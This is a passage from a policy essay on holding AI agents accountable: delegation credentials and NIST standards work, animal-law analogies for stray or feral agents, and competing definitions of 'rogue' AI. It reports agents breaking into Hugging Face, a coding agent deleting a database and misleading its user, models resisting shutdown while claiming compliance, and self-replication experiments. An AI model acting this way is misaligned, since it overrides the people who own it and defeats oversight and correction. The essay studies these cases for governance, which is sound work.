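Researchers have also tried to automatically identify which agent caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step where correcting the agent's mistake would have turned failure into success. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the logs. The best method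 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

An insurer who relied on that method would blame the wrong agent almost half the time. Later in 2025, a different team trained a small model, AgenTracer, for this job, and it beat much larger general models by up to 18% on the same logs. Current models are probably better still. But even a perfectly accurate method would identify only which agent made the decisive mistake. In the hinge order, that might be the buying service's agent, for writing "brass-finish". Whether the service should pay depends on its contract and on what the purchasing agent told it.

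### Credentials that can only narrow

The main technical remedy is to give every agent its own identity and make it carry signed proof of its authority. Many people give an agent their own password, so the records attribute the agent's actions to the person. NIST wants each agent to have a unique identifier, credentials and permissions bound to the user or system operating it.

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identifier should last for one task or for the agent's whole life. A single-task identifier is less useful to a thief, but makes it harder to notice that the same agent has upset six customers in separate negotiations in one month. One solution is to issue a new identifier for each task and keep a private record linking them to the agent.

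Most credentials today are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that the agent uses to sign each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Each agent also has to pass on no more authority than it received. If *Aₙ* is the set of actions allowed after *n* handovers and *Rₙ* is the set that the latest grant permits, then:

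*Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ ∩ Rₙ*

An action stays allowed only if every grant so far allows it. Macaroons, a format that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, enforce this with a one-way function *H*, whose output is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer makes a code from a secret and the credential's name, and each holder can add a restriction by making a new code from the old one:

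*code₀ = H(secret, name)*

*codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, restrictionₙ)*

When an agent delegates using a macaroon, the next agent receives the list of restrictions and only the newest code. If it deletes a restriction such as "returnable", the code no longer matches the list, and the agent can't work backwards to an earlier code that would. The issuer knows the secret used to make the first code, so it can recompute the sequence and check that the final code matches. Macaroons don't record who added each restriction, so assigning responsibility requires each agent to sign its grant with its own key.

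Existing standards only partly support tracing responsibility through a chain of agents. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program use another on somebody's behalf, has a 2020 extension that can list earlier actors inside a token. But services are supposed to treat those names as information only and decide access based on the current actor. NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* says such patterns suit one handover but don't fully cover an agent that delegates to a second, which then calls a third. NIST's post names Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the context down a chain and narrow the authority at each step.

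Narrowing does not by itself limit what sub-agents can spend in total. If the purchasing agent may spend £600 and gives three sub-agents a £600 limit each, together they can spend £1,800 without any of them exceeding its authority. Preventing this requires a running total, which the payment service is best placed to keep.

Payment companies have started to build in this kind of authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, which are signed statements of what a customer has agreed to. If the customer is present, she approves the exact basket. If she will be away, she signs a mandate in advance that sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

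Finally, the person who started the chain has to be able to revoke all the access delegated along it. Suppose every credential lasts ten minutes and the agent renews it while the work continues. If each agent can issue a new ten-minute credential just before its own expires, the fifth credential in the chain could expire nearly 50 minutes after the first was issued. A rule that no credential may outlive the one it came from brings the limit back to ten minutes. To cut off access sooner, the service that receives the final agent's requests has to check before each action whether anyone earlier in the chain has revoked a grant.

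### The hinge order with signatures

Suppose the joinery places its order again, and every agent signs what it passes on:

| Signed by | For | What the grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Purchasing agent | 400 solid brass hinges, returnable, £600 in all, until noon on Friday, at most four more handovers |
| Purchasing agent | Buying service's agent | The same, but £580 in all |
| Buying service's agent | Negotiating agent | Agree up to £510 for hinges and £70 for delivery, but pay for nothing |
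| Negotiating agent | Freight agent | Delivery of one pallet for up to £70 |
| Freight agent | Booking agent | One van on Thursday for up to £65 |

1. The negotiating agent finds hinges for £498 and sends the supplier the first three grants.
2. The supplier's software checks the bookkeeper's signature against the firm's published key. The bookkeeper's grant names the purchasing agent's key, which the software uses to check the second signature, and so on down the chain.
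3. It confirms that no grant is wider than the one before, that none has expired and that nobody has revoked any of them.
4. It sends the negotiating agent a random number to sign, which proves that the agent holds its key and hasn't merely copied the documents.
5. The supplier sends the basket to the purchasing agent, which authorises payment. The payment service compares £498 with the bookkeeper's £600 and records that £102 is left.
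6. The booking agent finds a van for £62. The haulier checks all five grants, and the payment service approves the second charge, for a total of £560.

If the negotiating agent had accepted a no-returns sale, the supplier's software would have rejected it at the third step because the bookkeeper's condition was still attached. If the pool postpones the job on Wednesday, the bookkeeper revokes her grant of authority, and the van booking fails because the haulier checks the authorization back to her signature. She still has to return any hinges the supplier has already sent.

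Revocation also doesn't erase data an agent has already received, so the negotiating agent will still have a record of what the joinery pays for hinges. A commenter under the NIST post, who works on a rival design, argues that revocation has to cover such data and that most designs don't do this.

### What NIST has produced so far

Much of this is still planned. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it supports industry-led standards and open protocols, and funds research on how agents prove their identity to people and to each other. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published on 5 February, includes questions about how to handle authority that an agent exercises on somebody's behalf and how to link the agent's actions to a human's permission.

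Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Companies such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare submitted proposals in response to a separate request for advice on agent security. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), these companies wanted unique verifiable credentials, limited authorisation, and revocation at machine speed. They agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

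NIST published its first blog post on the subject in August. In September, it published final guidelines on protecting access tokens, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) summarises the guidelines. NIST's second post, on design principles for managing agents' identities, followed on 27 October.

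That month NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which recommends that companies training and testing advanced agents limit communication between agents to intended channels and build ways to end their activity quickly. "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI. OpenAI's agents had shown the need for limits on communication in July, when they improvised a message board.

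NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* records that by November, NIST had released a summary of the responses to its concept paper and was still inviting comments. NIST was also still planning the demonstration that would show companies how to combine existing standards. A buyer who wants signed delegation chains today has to build them from those standards and persuade every supplier to check them.

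### Objections

A full chain exposes a lot of information to strangers. The supplier in the example would see that the negotiating agent could pay up to £510, and might well ask for nearly that much. It would also learn the joinery's name, which the buying service may want to keep private in case the two start dealing directly. Cryptography can hide much of this. The payment service could confirm that a price is within the limit without revealing the limit, and the supplier could receive a code that only a court or an agreed third party can match to the joinery. But someone then has to run the matching service, and anyone who breaks into it can see who is buying what from whom.

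Stolen keys are a harder problem, because a signature proves only that somebody used the key. The former Coupang engineer described earlier created login tokens that the company's systems accepted as genuine. Proof of possession doesn't help if the thief has the key, or if a planted instruction causes the agent to sign. NIST also warns about agents that run on an employee's computer under her account, since they can act as her with all her permissions. A valid chain of signatures may then wrongly identify an innocent person as responsible, and look more convincing than an ordinary log would.

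Many agents will also stay outside any such scheme. NIST's first effort covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST concedes that a business dealing with the public may not be able to tell an agent from a human. If the haulier's agent can't read signed grants, the record ends there, even if the first four parties kept theirs carefully. The joinery could refuse to deal with such an agent, but small hauliers may be cheaper, and a rule that excluded them would favour whichever large companies built the scheme. Criminals have no reason to join, so honest firms would bear most of the cost.

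The most serious objection is that a complete record may not lead to anyone who understood the decision. Another commenter on NIST's post observes that the original intent can get lost even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Suppose the supplier's catalogue wrongly lists a plated hinge as solid brass, and a photograph shows a magnet sticking to it. The negotiating agent saw the photograph but didn't know why brass mattered, and the bookkeeper, who knew about the damp, never saw it. Every signature is valid, but neither of them had enough information to see that the hinges would rust.

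Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to distinguish clearly between what a human intended and what an agent did. Such records would at least show that the bookkeeper never chose plated steel, and might keep her out of Elish's crumple zone. The grant could also state its purpose ("for a damp room, must not rust"), but a person or another agent would have to check whether the hinge satisfies it, because a signature check cannot do that.

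A shorter chain would also help. If the purchasing agent bought directly from a supplier that delivers its own goods, there would be one handover instead of five, and the record's 95% reliability would not fall with each further handover. The joinery might pay £30 more for its hinges, but when they rusted the bookkeeper would have only one log to read and one supplier to call.

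## Domestic, stray, feral and wild animals as a comparison

Animals, like software agents, can do damage they can't pay for, so courts have long had to decide which person should pay. The courts' rules cover animals that escape and animals whose owners give them up. Writers on AI have begun to use words for these animals, especially "feral". Parts of the comparison are useful, but the words have different meanings in biology, animal rescue and court.

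### What the words mean

Biologists call a lineage *domesticated* if people have bred it over many generations, and *wild* if they haven't. *The Selfish Machine* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, gives human control of reproduction as the usual criterion and treats domestication as a matter of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, because most choose their own mates.

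Tameness is a trait of the individual animal. A hand-raised wolf may be tame, but it is still a wild animal, and its cubs won't inherit the tameness. A cat that grew up in a barn without human contact is an untamed member of a domesticated species. Domesticated animals aren't always safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight.

Animal welfare groups usually classify cats and dogs by their experience of people. A *stray* has lived with people and lost its home, so it may approach a stranger and can often settle with a new family. A *feral* animal lives without human contact and tends to avoid it. A feral population sustains itself by breeding, so many of its members have never had an owner. Usage varies, and the World Organisation for Animal Health has counted any dog roaming outside a person's direct control as a stray, even if it has an owner.

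### Who answers for an animal

The common law treated owning an animal and paying for its damage as separate questions. Law Dictionary's *Ferae Naturae* gives the ownership rule from William Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries*. A wild animal belongs to its captor only while it is in his power, unless it has *animus revertendi*, an intention to return, which only its habit of returning can prove. A homing pigeon therefore still belongs to its keeper while it is out flying. A domestic animal that strays remains its owner's property whether or not it comes back, according to another Law Dictionary entry.

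In the American case *Mullett v. Bradley*, a sea lion escaped and travelled about 70 miles. According to Lexplug's *Mullett v. Bradley*, the owner lost ownership of it because it had shown no habit of returning. It made no difference that sea lions weren't native to the region.

On damage, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the older strict-liability rules in England and Wales. It defines a dangerous species as one that people in the British Islands don't commonly domesticate, and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or to make any damage severe. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it does, however carefully they kept it. For other animals, the keeper is strictly liable only if three conditions hold:

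- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe.
- That likelihood came from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or usual only at certain times or in certain circumstances.
- The keeper knew about those characteristics, or an employee did while in charge of the animal.

There are exceptions, for example if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Victims who can't meet the conditions may still be able to sue for negligence. An Oxford University Press textbook chapter gives the example of *Draper v Hodder*, in which the owner of a pack of terriers was liable for their attack on a neighbour's child because he had failed to control or train them properly.

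Under section 6 of the Act, an animal's keeper is anyone who owns or possesses it, or who heads a household in which a child under 16 owns or possesses it. Someone who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. If a tame wolf runs away permanently, its owner may lose ownership of it under Blackstone's rule but still has to pay for any sheep it kills. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976* has the same rule about former keepers, but it defines a keeper by possession alone.

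### Matching the words to agents

A stray is the closest match for an unwatched agent. The joinery's forgotten purchasing agent still obeys whoever has its password, so the firm could assign it to a new employee, much as a stray dog can be rehomed. But a stray has usually lost its food and shelter, while the agent still has its server, its logins and the firm's card. It is more like a dog left in an empty house with an automatic feeder, where outsiders would not notice the neglect.

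The tide-table agent resembles a cat that a whole street feeds. It has no owner, but it depends on people and serves them, so "feral" describes it poorly.

A feral population corresponds to a line of agents that copies itself and lasts without human help. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. But copying alone doesn't make a line self-sustaining. The Conficker worm, for example, was slowly dying out even though it spread by itself.

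Natural selection also requires copies to differ in ways they pass on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve, and to set measurable thresholds for intervening. One threshold could be the rate at which new copies replace lost ones.

No AI agent is equivalent to a wild animal, because every agent descends from systems that people built. A commenter on one of Boudry's essays concludes that AI could become feral but never wild.

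An animal's habit of returning corresponds to an agent's continued responsiveness to its owner. Blackstone's rule is useful because it depends on an animal's conduct, which people can observe without knowing its intentions. An assessor could similarly send a forgotten agent a small correction from its owner's account and see whether its work changes. One successful test isn't enough, since the change may not last.

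Blackstone's rule would work badly for liability, because an owner who was responsible for an agent only while it kept responding would escape liability just as the agent became hardest to control. The keeper rule prevents this for animals.

### Would the keeper rule settle who answers for an abandoned agent?

The 1971 Act covers only animals, so Parliament would have to pass a new law to apply its rule to software. The rule would work well for an agent with a known last owner. The joinery, for example, would remain the keeper of its forgotten agent until someone else took the agent over, even if the joinery announced that it had given it up.

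The rule on employees' knowledge would help too. Suppose the bookkeeper noticed in January that the agent sometimes writes scripts that overload suppliers' websites, and left in March without telling anyone. If the agent did this again in June, the firm couldn't claim it didn't know about the problem, because she had known while she was in charge of the agent.

Hosts would need to know whether they were responsible for the agents on their servers. DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024) describes a woman whose retired racehorse kicked her in the face. She said the defendants had frightened it with a tractor. DWF, which represented the defendants, persuaded the court to strike out her claim under the Act because they weren't the horse's keepers, and she appealed. According to the firm, earlier cases had established that merely having an animal on your land doesn't make you its keeper. By analogy,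 renting a server to the joinery wouldn't make the server company responsible for the agent.

Under the Act, a person doesn't become an animal's keeper merely by taking it in to stop it causing damage or to return it to its owner. A similar exemption would let a security firm seize control of a runaway agent without becoming liable for what the agent had been doing.

The Act also provides a way to end the uncertainty about horses left on land in England without permission. The person who detains the horse must notify the police, and the owner if known, within 24 hours. If nobody entitled to the horse claims it and pays for the damage and expenses within 96 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays, it belongs to the person who detained it, who may sell or destroy it. Under the same rule, a host that suspended an agent at noon on a Saturday could delete it at the end of the following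 Thursday. That may be too soon for a small firm whose only bookkeeper is on holiday, and the host should keep a copy of the logs.

The rule doesn't help a victim find an anonymous owner. If the tide-table agent's makers still count as its keepers, the victim knows to sue the makers but doesn't know who they are.

The Act is harder to apply to copies, because it doesn't mention offspring and an animal born in a feral colony may never have had a keeper whose responsibility could continue. If the joinery's agent copied itself onto strangers' computers and the number of copies doubled every five days, there would be 1,024 after 50 days. If "possession" included having a copy on your computer, each victim of the break-ins would become a keeper. A better rule would hold the last keeper of the original responsible for every copy, but an eleven-person joinery couldn't pay for the damage a thousand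 agents might do.

### Robots as animals

Proposals to apply animal law to machines predate today's agents. In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues refined this in *Liability in Robotics* (2010) by separating dangerous robots from safe ones and modelling bans or restrictions on dangerous robots on those for dangerous dogs.

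Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, popularized the comparison in her book *The New Breed*. According to *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022), it appeals because lawyers can fit robots into existing rules without first agreeing on what autonomy is. European courts once tried pigs for attacking children, and Darling warns that some proposals for robots come close to repeating the mistake of blaming the animal. In an ISPR interview, *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, she also bases the comparison on robots' ability to comfort people in places where therapy animals can't go, though this is less relevant to agents that make purchases.

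Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018). They argue that an owner can only train an animal that already exists, whereas people create the whole robot and understand its circuitry completely. They agree that makers and owners should be liable, but their reason is that robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability. A critique published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly objects to John Sullins's comparison of robots with dogs that share moral responsibility, arguing that a machine comes directly from human engineering.

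The philosopher John Danaher answers Johnson and Verdicchio in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He doubts that anyone fully understands a robot built by a large team from parts made by others, and points out that some of its software may be opaque. His reply still holds, because today's developers can't fully explain how their own models work.

Danaher also observes that people could control animals much more tightly than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes in its brain. Danaher thinks the main reason the law doesn't require dog owners to use such devices is that doing so would be cruel. How much control an owner must keep therefore depends partly on whether what they own can suffer. If an AI agent can't suffer, a court could reasonably expect its owner to have installed a reliable off-switch.

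Johnson and Verdicchio are still right that animal law leaves out the developer's counterpart, the breeder. The 1971 Act makes keepers liable and doesn't mention breeders, but a model's developer may know far more about its faults than the joinery does. A keeper rule for agents would therefore need product liability alongside it.

### Where agents differ from animals

A dog takes about nine weeks to produce a litter, while an agent that calls a commercial model can start another copy of itself in seconds. If a feral dog learns to open bins, its pups don't inherit the skill. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised a 2026 paper on AI evolution, expects that AI systems able to evolve could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve themselves by design. Laws that give people days to recapture an animal may therefore be too slow if applied to agents.

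Many released pets cope badly because they have never had to find food. A released agent, however, keeps all its skills, and it may also keep the habits its developer trained into it. The commenter on Boudry's essay makes this point about feral dogs, which are still more likely to lick people than bite them because of how people bred their ancestors. This is somewhat reassuring if the developer trained the model well, but anyone with the weights can train the good habits out.

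An agent also has to pay for computing power or steal it. Ball compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to a new species entering an ecosystem, and argues in Hyperdimensional that running costs are the only limit on copying that comes from the technology itself. A feral cat can live on mice, but an agent depends on computing power that a hosting company or bank may be able to cut off.

Finally, unlike a feral cat, an agent has a manufacturer. Investigators may be able to trace it to the company that trained its model, even if nobody knows who released it. That company might know how the model behaves and how to stop it.

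### Does "feral" imply a motive?

Boudry and Friederich classify an agent as domesticated or feral according to who controls its reproduction, regardless of what it wants. A military AI that people designed to kill would be domesticated, and a harmless program that copied itself without supervision would be feral. In everyday English, though, "feral" suggests savagery. An article republished by Stuff warns that AI could "escape and run feral", and many readers will picture AI that has turned against people.

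*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry discusses the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He draws nearly the same distinction, but argues that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than the paper suggests.

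In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers several of their objections. They argue that breeders selected animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass people and are no harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. They also argue that open weights let countless users shape AI, which looks more like ecology than farming. He answers that thousands of separate breeders produced the many kinds of dog, and that this was still breeding. This seems right as long as a person decides which copies keep running.

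Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Imperfect attempts to remove self-copying agents would favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say the danger is nearer, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by breaking into other machines. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability could let evolution begin. They add that even breeding can go wrong, because tests of behaviour may miss rare, catastrophic faults. Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected for behaviour they didn't understand, but this overlooks scale, since a developer's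 mistake might affect every agent that runs on the model rather than a single litter.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that evolved creatures have drives tied to their own survival, while an AI system has only the narrow targets that people give it. He says it will sit there forever if nobody asks it a question. That describes a chatbot better than an agent on a timer, which starts work at six every morning without being asked.

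Commenters on Boudry's essay cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence against him, and one calls the agents' conduct functional self-preservation. But the agents never copied themselves to other machines, so they weren't feral in his sense, and some even sacrificed their own runs.

Anyone who calls an agent feral should therefore say exactly what it does, such as "it copies itself, and nobody chooses which copies keep running". If the agent only ignored its owner, calling it feral would mislead readers into thinking there are others like it.

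## Deciding which agents to call rogue

Boudry and his critics roughly agree that "feral" AI is AI that reproduces without human control. "Rogue" has no comparable shared meaning. Journalists have used it for companies' own misbehaving assistants and for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and researchers have used it for systems that nobody had built yet. An agent can be rogue by one definition and not by another, so readers who see "rogue agent" in an incident report need to know which definition the writer used.

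### Six criteria

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a potentially rogue AI as "an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to much of humanity, "potentially endangering our societies and even our species or the biosphere". A system can meet this definition before it has done anything, and without disobeying anyone, since Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person who builds one on purpose to destroy humanity. He also describes an accidental route, in which people ask an AI system to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions weren't clear enough about what counts as harm.

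The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common security risks, calls an agent rogue if it has left its authorised purpose. "Rogue Agents" is the tenth entry on its list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Sotiropoulos (2026) showed a more specific draft on slides in *Agentic Security*: "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows". *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures, applies the category to any agent that "behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorized scope", including agents that an attacker operates.

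METR, whose report on AI companies was mentioned earlier, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Inside a company, it is fairly clear whose knowledge and permission matter.

Active evasion is a fourth criterion. The closest published wording is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Two of the paper's seven warning signs are self-preserving behaviour, described as "Actions to avoid shutdown, correction, or replacement", and scheming, which includes planning to evade oversight.

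The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "loss of control" rather than "rogue", and applies it based on whether anyone could regain control. The 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), uses the term for scenarios where "one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside of anyone's control" and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition also includes cases where recovery is possible but expensive, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

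The institute's own definition of loss of control combines two of these ideas. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe "a hypothetical state in which an AI system diverges from authorized constraints" so far that "the human operator is no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. This excludes agents that overstep but are easy to stop, as well as unstoppable agents that keep to their limits.

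The decision about whether to call an agent rogue shouldn't wait for proof of a misaligned motive, meaning a goal at odds with what people want, though an investigator can record a suspected one. Many readers will picture such a motive, Bengio considers it a likely cause of catastrophe, and misalignment comes first in OWASP's summary. But observers can rarely verify a motive, and an agent's own explanation may be false. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in the shutdown experiments described earlier, some models claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown. Stix and colleagues also point out that an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment.

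### Apollo's scale for events

Stix and colleagues at the safety company Apollo Research grade events, rather than the agents that caused them, on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

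| Degree | Meaning | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions | Under $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | $1.4 billion or more |
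| Strict loss of control | Maximum damage, impossible to contain | Human extinction | About $550 trillion |

They reached these categories by reading 130 works on the future of AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and the other four ended in extinction. To fit such different sums on one graph, they used a logarithmic score:

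*score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)*

An event that cost $10,000 would score 27. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

Stix and colleagues wrote for government officials who prepare for emergencies, and grading events suits that audience. Researchers haven't agreed which abilities or tendencies would let an AI system cause a loss of control, so officials have no reliable way to grade the systems. They know how to rank disasters by cost, and Stix and colleagues took their lower boundary from a 2011 American risk assessment that covered floods and earthquakes. Outcomes also depend on where an agent works. The same fault in the same agent could empty one person's inbox or erase a hospital's records, and the two events would need very different responses.

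The drawback is that an agent's owner learns little from the grade. The wiped database in the table comes from a well-known incident involving the coding service Replit, which Stix and colleagues consider too small to count as loss of control. OWASP uses the same incident as its example of a rogue agent. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted the data and then gave misleading answers about it. The two verdicts are compatible because Stix and colleagues are judging the damage, while OWASP is judging the agent's behavior. But someone deciding whether to keep running that agent would care much more about its behavior.

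The scale also rests on less data than the graph suggests. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on one diagonal line, which leaves no place for an agent that is nearly impossible to remove but has done little damage so far. Stix and colleagues also infer from the absence of small scenarios that "loss of control" shouldn't cover today's incidents. This absence is weak evidence, because people who write about the future of AI have more reason to imagine a pandemic than a deleted inbox.

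### Rogue and sovereign agents

Dean Ball, who proposed registering ownerless agents, treats being rogue and being sovereign as separate questions. In Hyperdimensional, he calls the Hugging Face intruders rogue because they reached the company's network "without the knowledge or approval of any human". They weren't sovereign, because OpenAI could still have switched them off.

| | Not sovereign | Sovereign |
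|---|---|---|
| **Not rogue** | The joinery's purchasing agent. Its owner supervises it. | An agent that lives off lawful work. Businesses can trade with it under an identifier. |
| **Rogue** | The Hugging Face intruders. Their owner can shut them down. | An agent that lives off fraud and keeps copies with many hosts. Hosts, banks and police have to act together. |

The table is useful because each box needs a different response. An agent can move between boxes. The intruders would have moved from the bottom left to the bottom right if they had copied their weights to machines elsewhere and found a way to pay for those machines.

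Ball never defines "rogue", and he seems to use it in two senses. The intruders were rogue in the sense that no human had approved what they did. But nobody approves what a sovereign agent does either, and Ball thinks some sovereign agents could be useful members of the economy. He judges sovereign agents by whether they obey the law. One that publishes tide times without anyone's permission would be rogue in the first sense but not in the second.

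### The same six cases under each criterion

The differences are easier to see when every criterion faces the same cases:

- The *mail deleter* is Summer Yue's assistant, which lost an instruction and started deleting her email.
- The *forgotten bot* is the joinery's purchasing agent after the bookkeeper has left.
- The *intruders* are OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.
- The *self-funded agent* is the tide-table agent some years on. It now runs open weights on servers that it rents in four countries, any copy can restart the others, and it breaks no law.
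- The *criminal's agent* sends out fake invoices exactly as its operator tells it to.
- The *stolen model* is a leading commercial model. A thief has copied the weights, and it does whatever he asks.

Ball judged the intruders himself. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the published wording to the case. "Unclear" means the wording allows either answer. A dagger marks a verdict that is hard to accept as a guide to which agents are rogue.

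| Criterion | Mail deleter | Forgotten bot | Intruders | Self-funded agent | Criminal's agent | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could cause catastrophe (Bengio) | No | No | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |
| Harmful or deceptive outside its authorised purpose (OWASP, as the registry applies it) | Yes† | No | Yes | No | Yes† | Yes† |
| Runs without human knowledge or permission (METR) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
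| Actively evades control | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Beyond anyone's control (*International AI Safety Report*) | No | No | No† | Yes† | No | No |
| Oversteps, and the operator can't reverse it (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Degree of loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Deviation | Deviation at most | Deviation† | Nothing to grade | Nothing to grade | Nothing to grade |
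| Rogue or sovereign (Ball) | Neither | Neither | Rogue | Sovereign | Neither | Neither |

No two rows match. The forgotten bot is the only case without a clear "yes", which seems right, because the agent is still doing its job even though the firm has stopped overseeing it.

OWASP's category produces the classifications that are hardest to accept. The agent that sends fake invoices does what its operator tells it to do, so calling it rogue directs attention to the software when the police should be looking for the operator. The same goes for the stolen model. Yue's assistant did overstep when it deleted her mail, and the IT company AHEAD presents incidents at Meta, where she works, as early examples of the risks on OWASP's list. But calling the assistant rogue puts an agent that lost an instruction in the same category as agents that broke into another company. Sotiropoulos's draft wording,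 which refers to "compromised or malicious" agents, would probably exclude Yue's assistant.

These verdicts do less harm in a security catalogue than in a headline, where a newspaper reader sees only the one word. An analyst who searches a catalogue for "rogue" wants every case that might be relevant and can discard those that aren't. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigns 964 codes to 451 incidents, and more than three-quarters of the incidents have several. It presents the codes as an index of how things went wrong, not as a measure of severity.

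The *International AI Safety Report* gives the oddest results, because its wording excludes the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI could still shut down, but includes a harmless agent that publishes tide times. The report is about danger to society, and its wording was never offered as a definition of "rogue". The two cases do show that an agent can be beyond control without misbehaving, and can misbehave badly while someone can still shut it down. "Deviation" doesn't fit the intruders well either. Nothing suggests that they did $1.4 billion of damage, but their attack went on for days before their owner noticed, so it was hardly easy to contain.

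Several of the unclear verdicts depend on a word or two. METR's definition doesn't specify which human has to know or give permission. The thief knows that the stolen model is running and consents to it, while its developer may not know and certainly hasn't agreed. The institute's definition is unclear because of the "or" in "prevent, constrain, or revert". Yue and OpenAI both lost control if losing one of these abilities is enough, but neither did if an operator must lose all three, because both eventually stopped their agents.

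Two other cases are unclear. The criminal's agent hides from the police but not from its operator, and people disagree about who is entitled to control it. The self-funded agent's copies make it hard to shut down, but they also protect it against power cuts, so people disagree about why it has them.

Bengio's criterion depends on what a system could do, not on who runs it. If the stolen model could cause a catastrophe on the thief's machines, it could presumably have done so on the developer's. This makes his definition useful to a government deciding which systems people may build, but not to someone sorting a hundred agents that all run on the same model.

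### An early threshold or a late one

The main argument for calling agents rogue early is that it gives people time to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually, and they warn that AI systems can act faster than people respond. An early threshold can also be simple to apply. Anyone who can see an agent's permissions and log can check whether it exceeded those permissions, without having to judge whether civilisation is at risk. Even Stix and colleagues, who want to reserve "loss of control" for large events, accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse ones.

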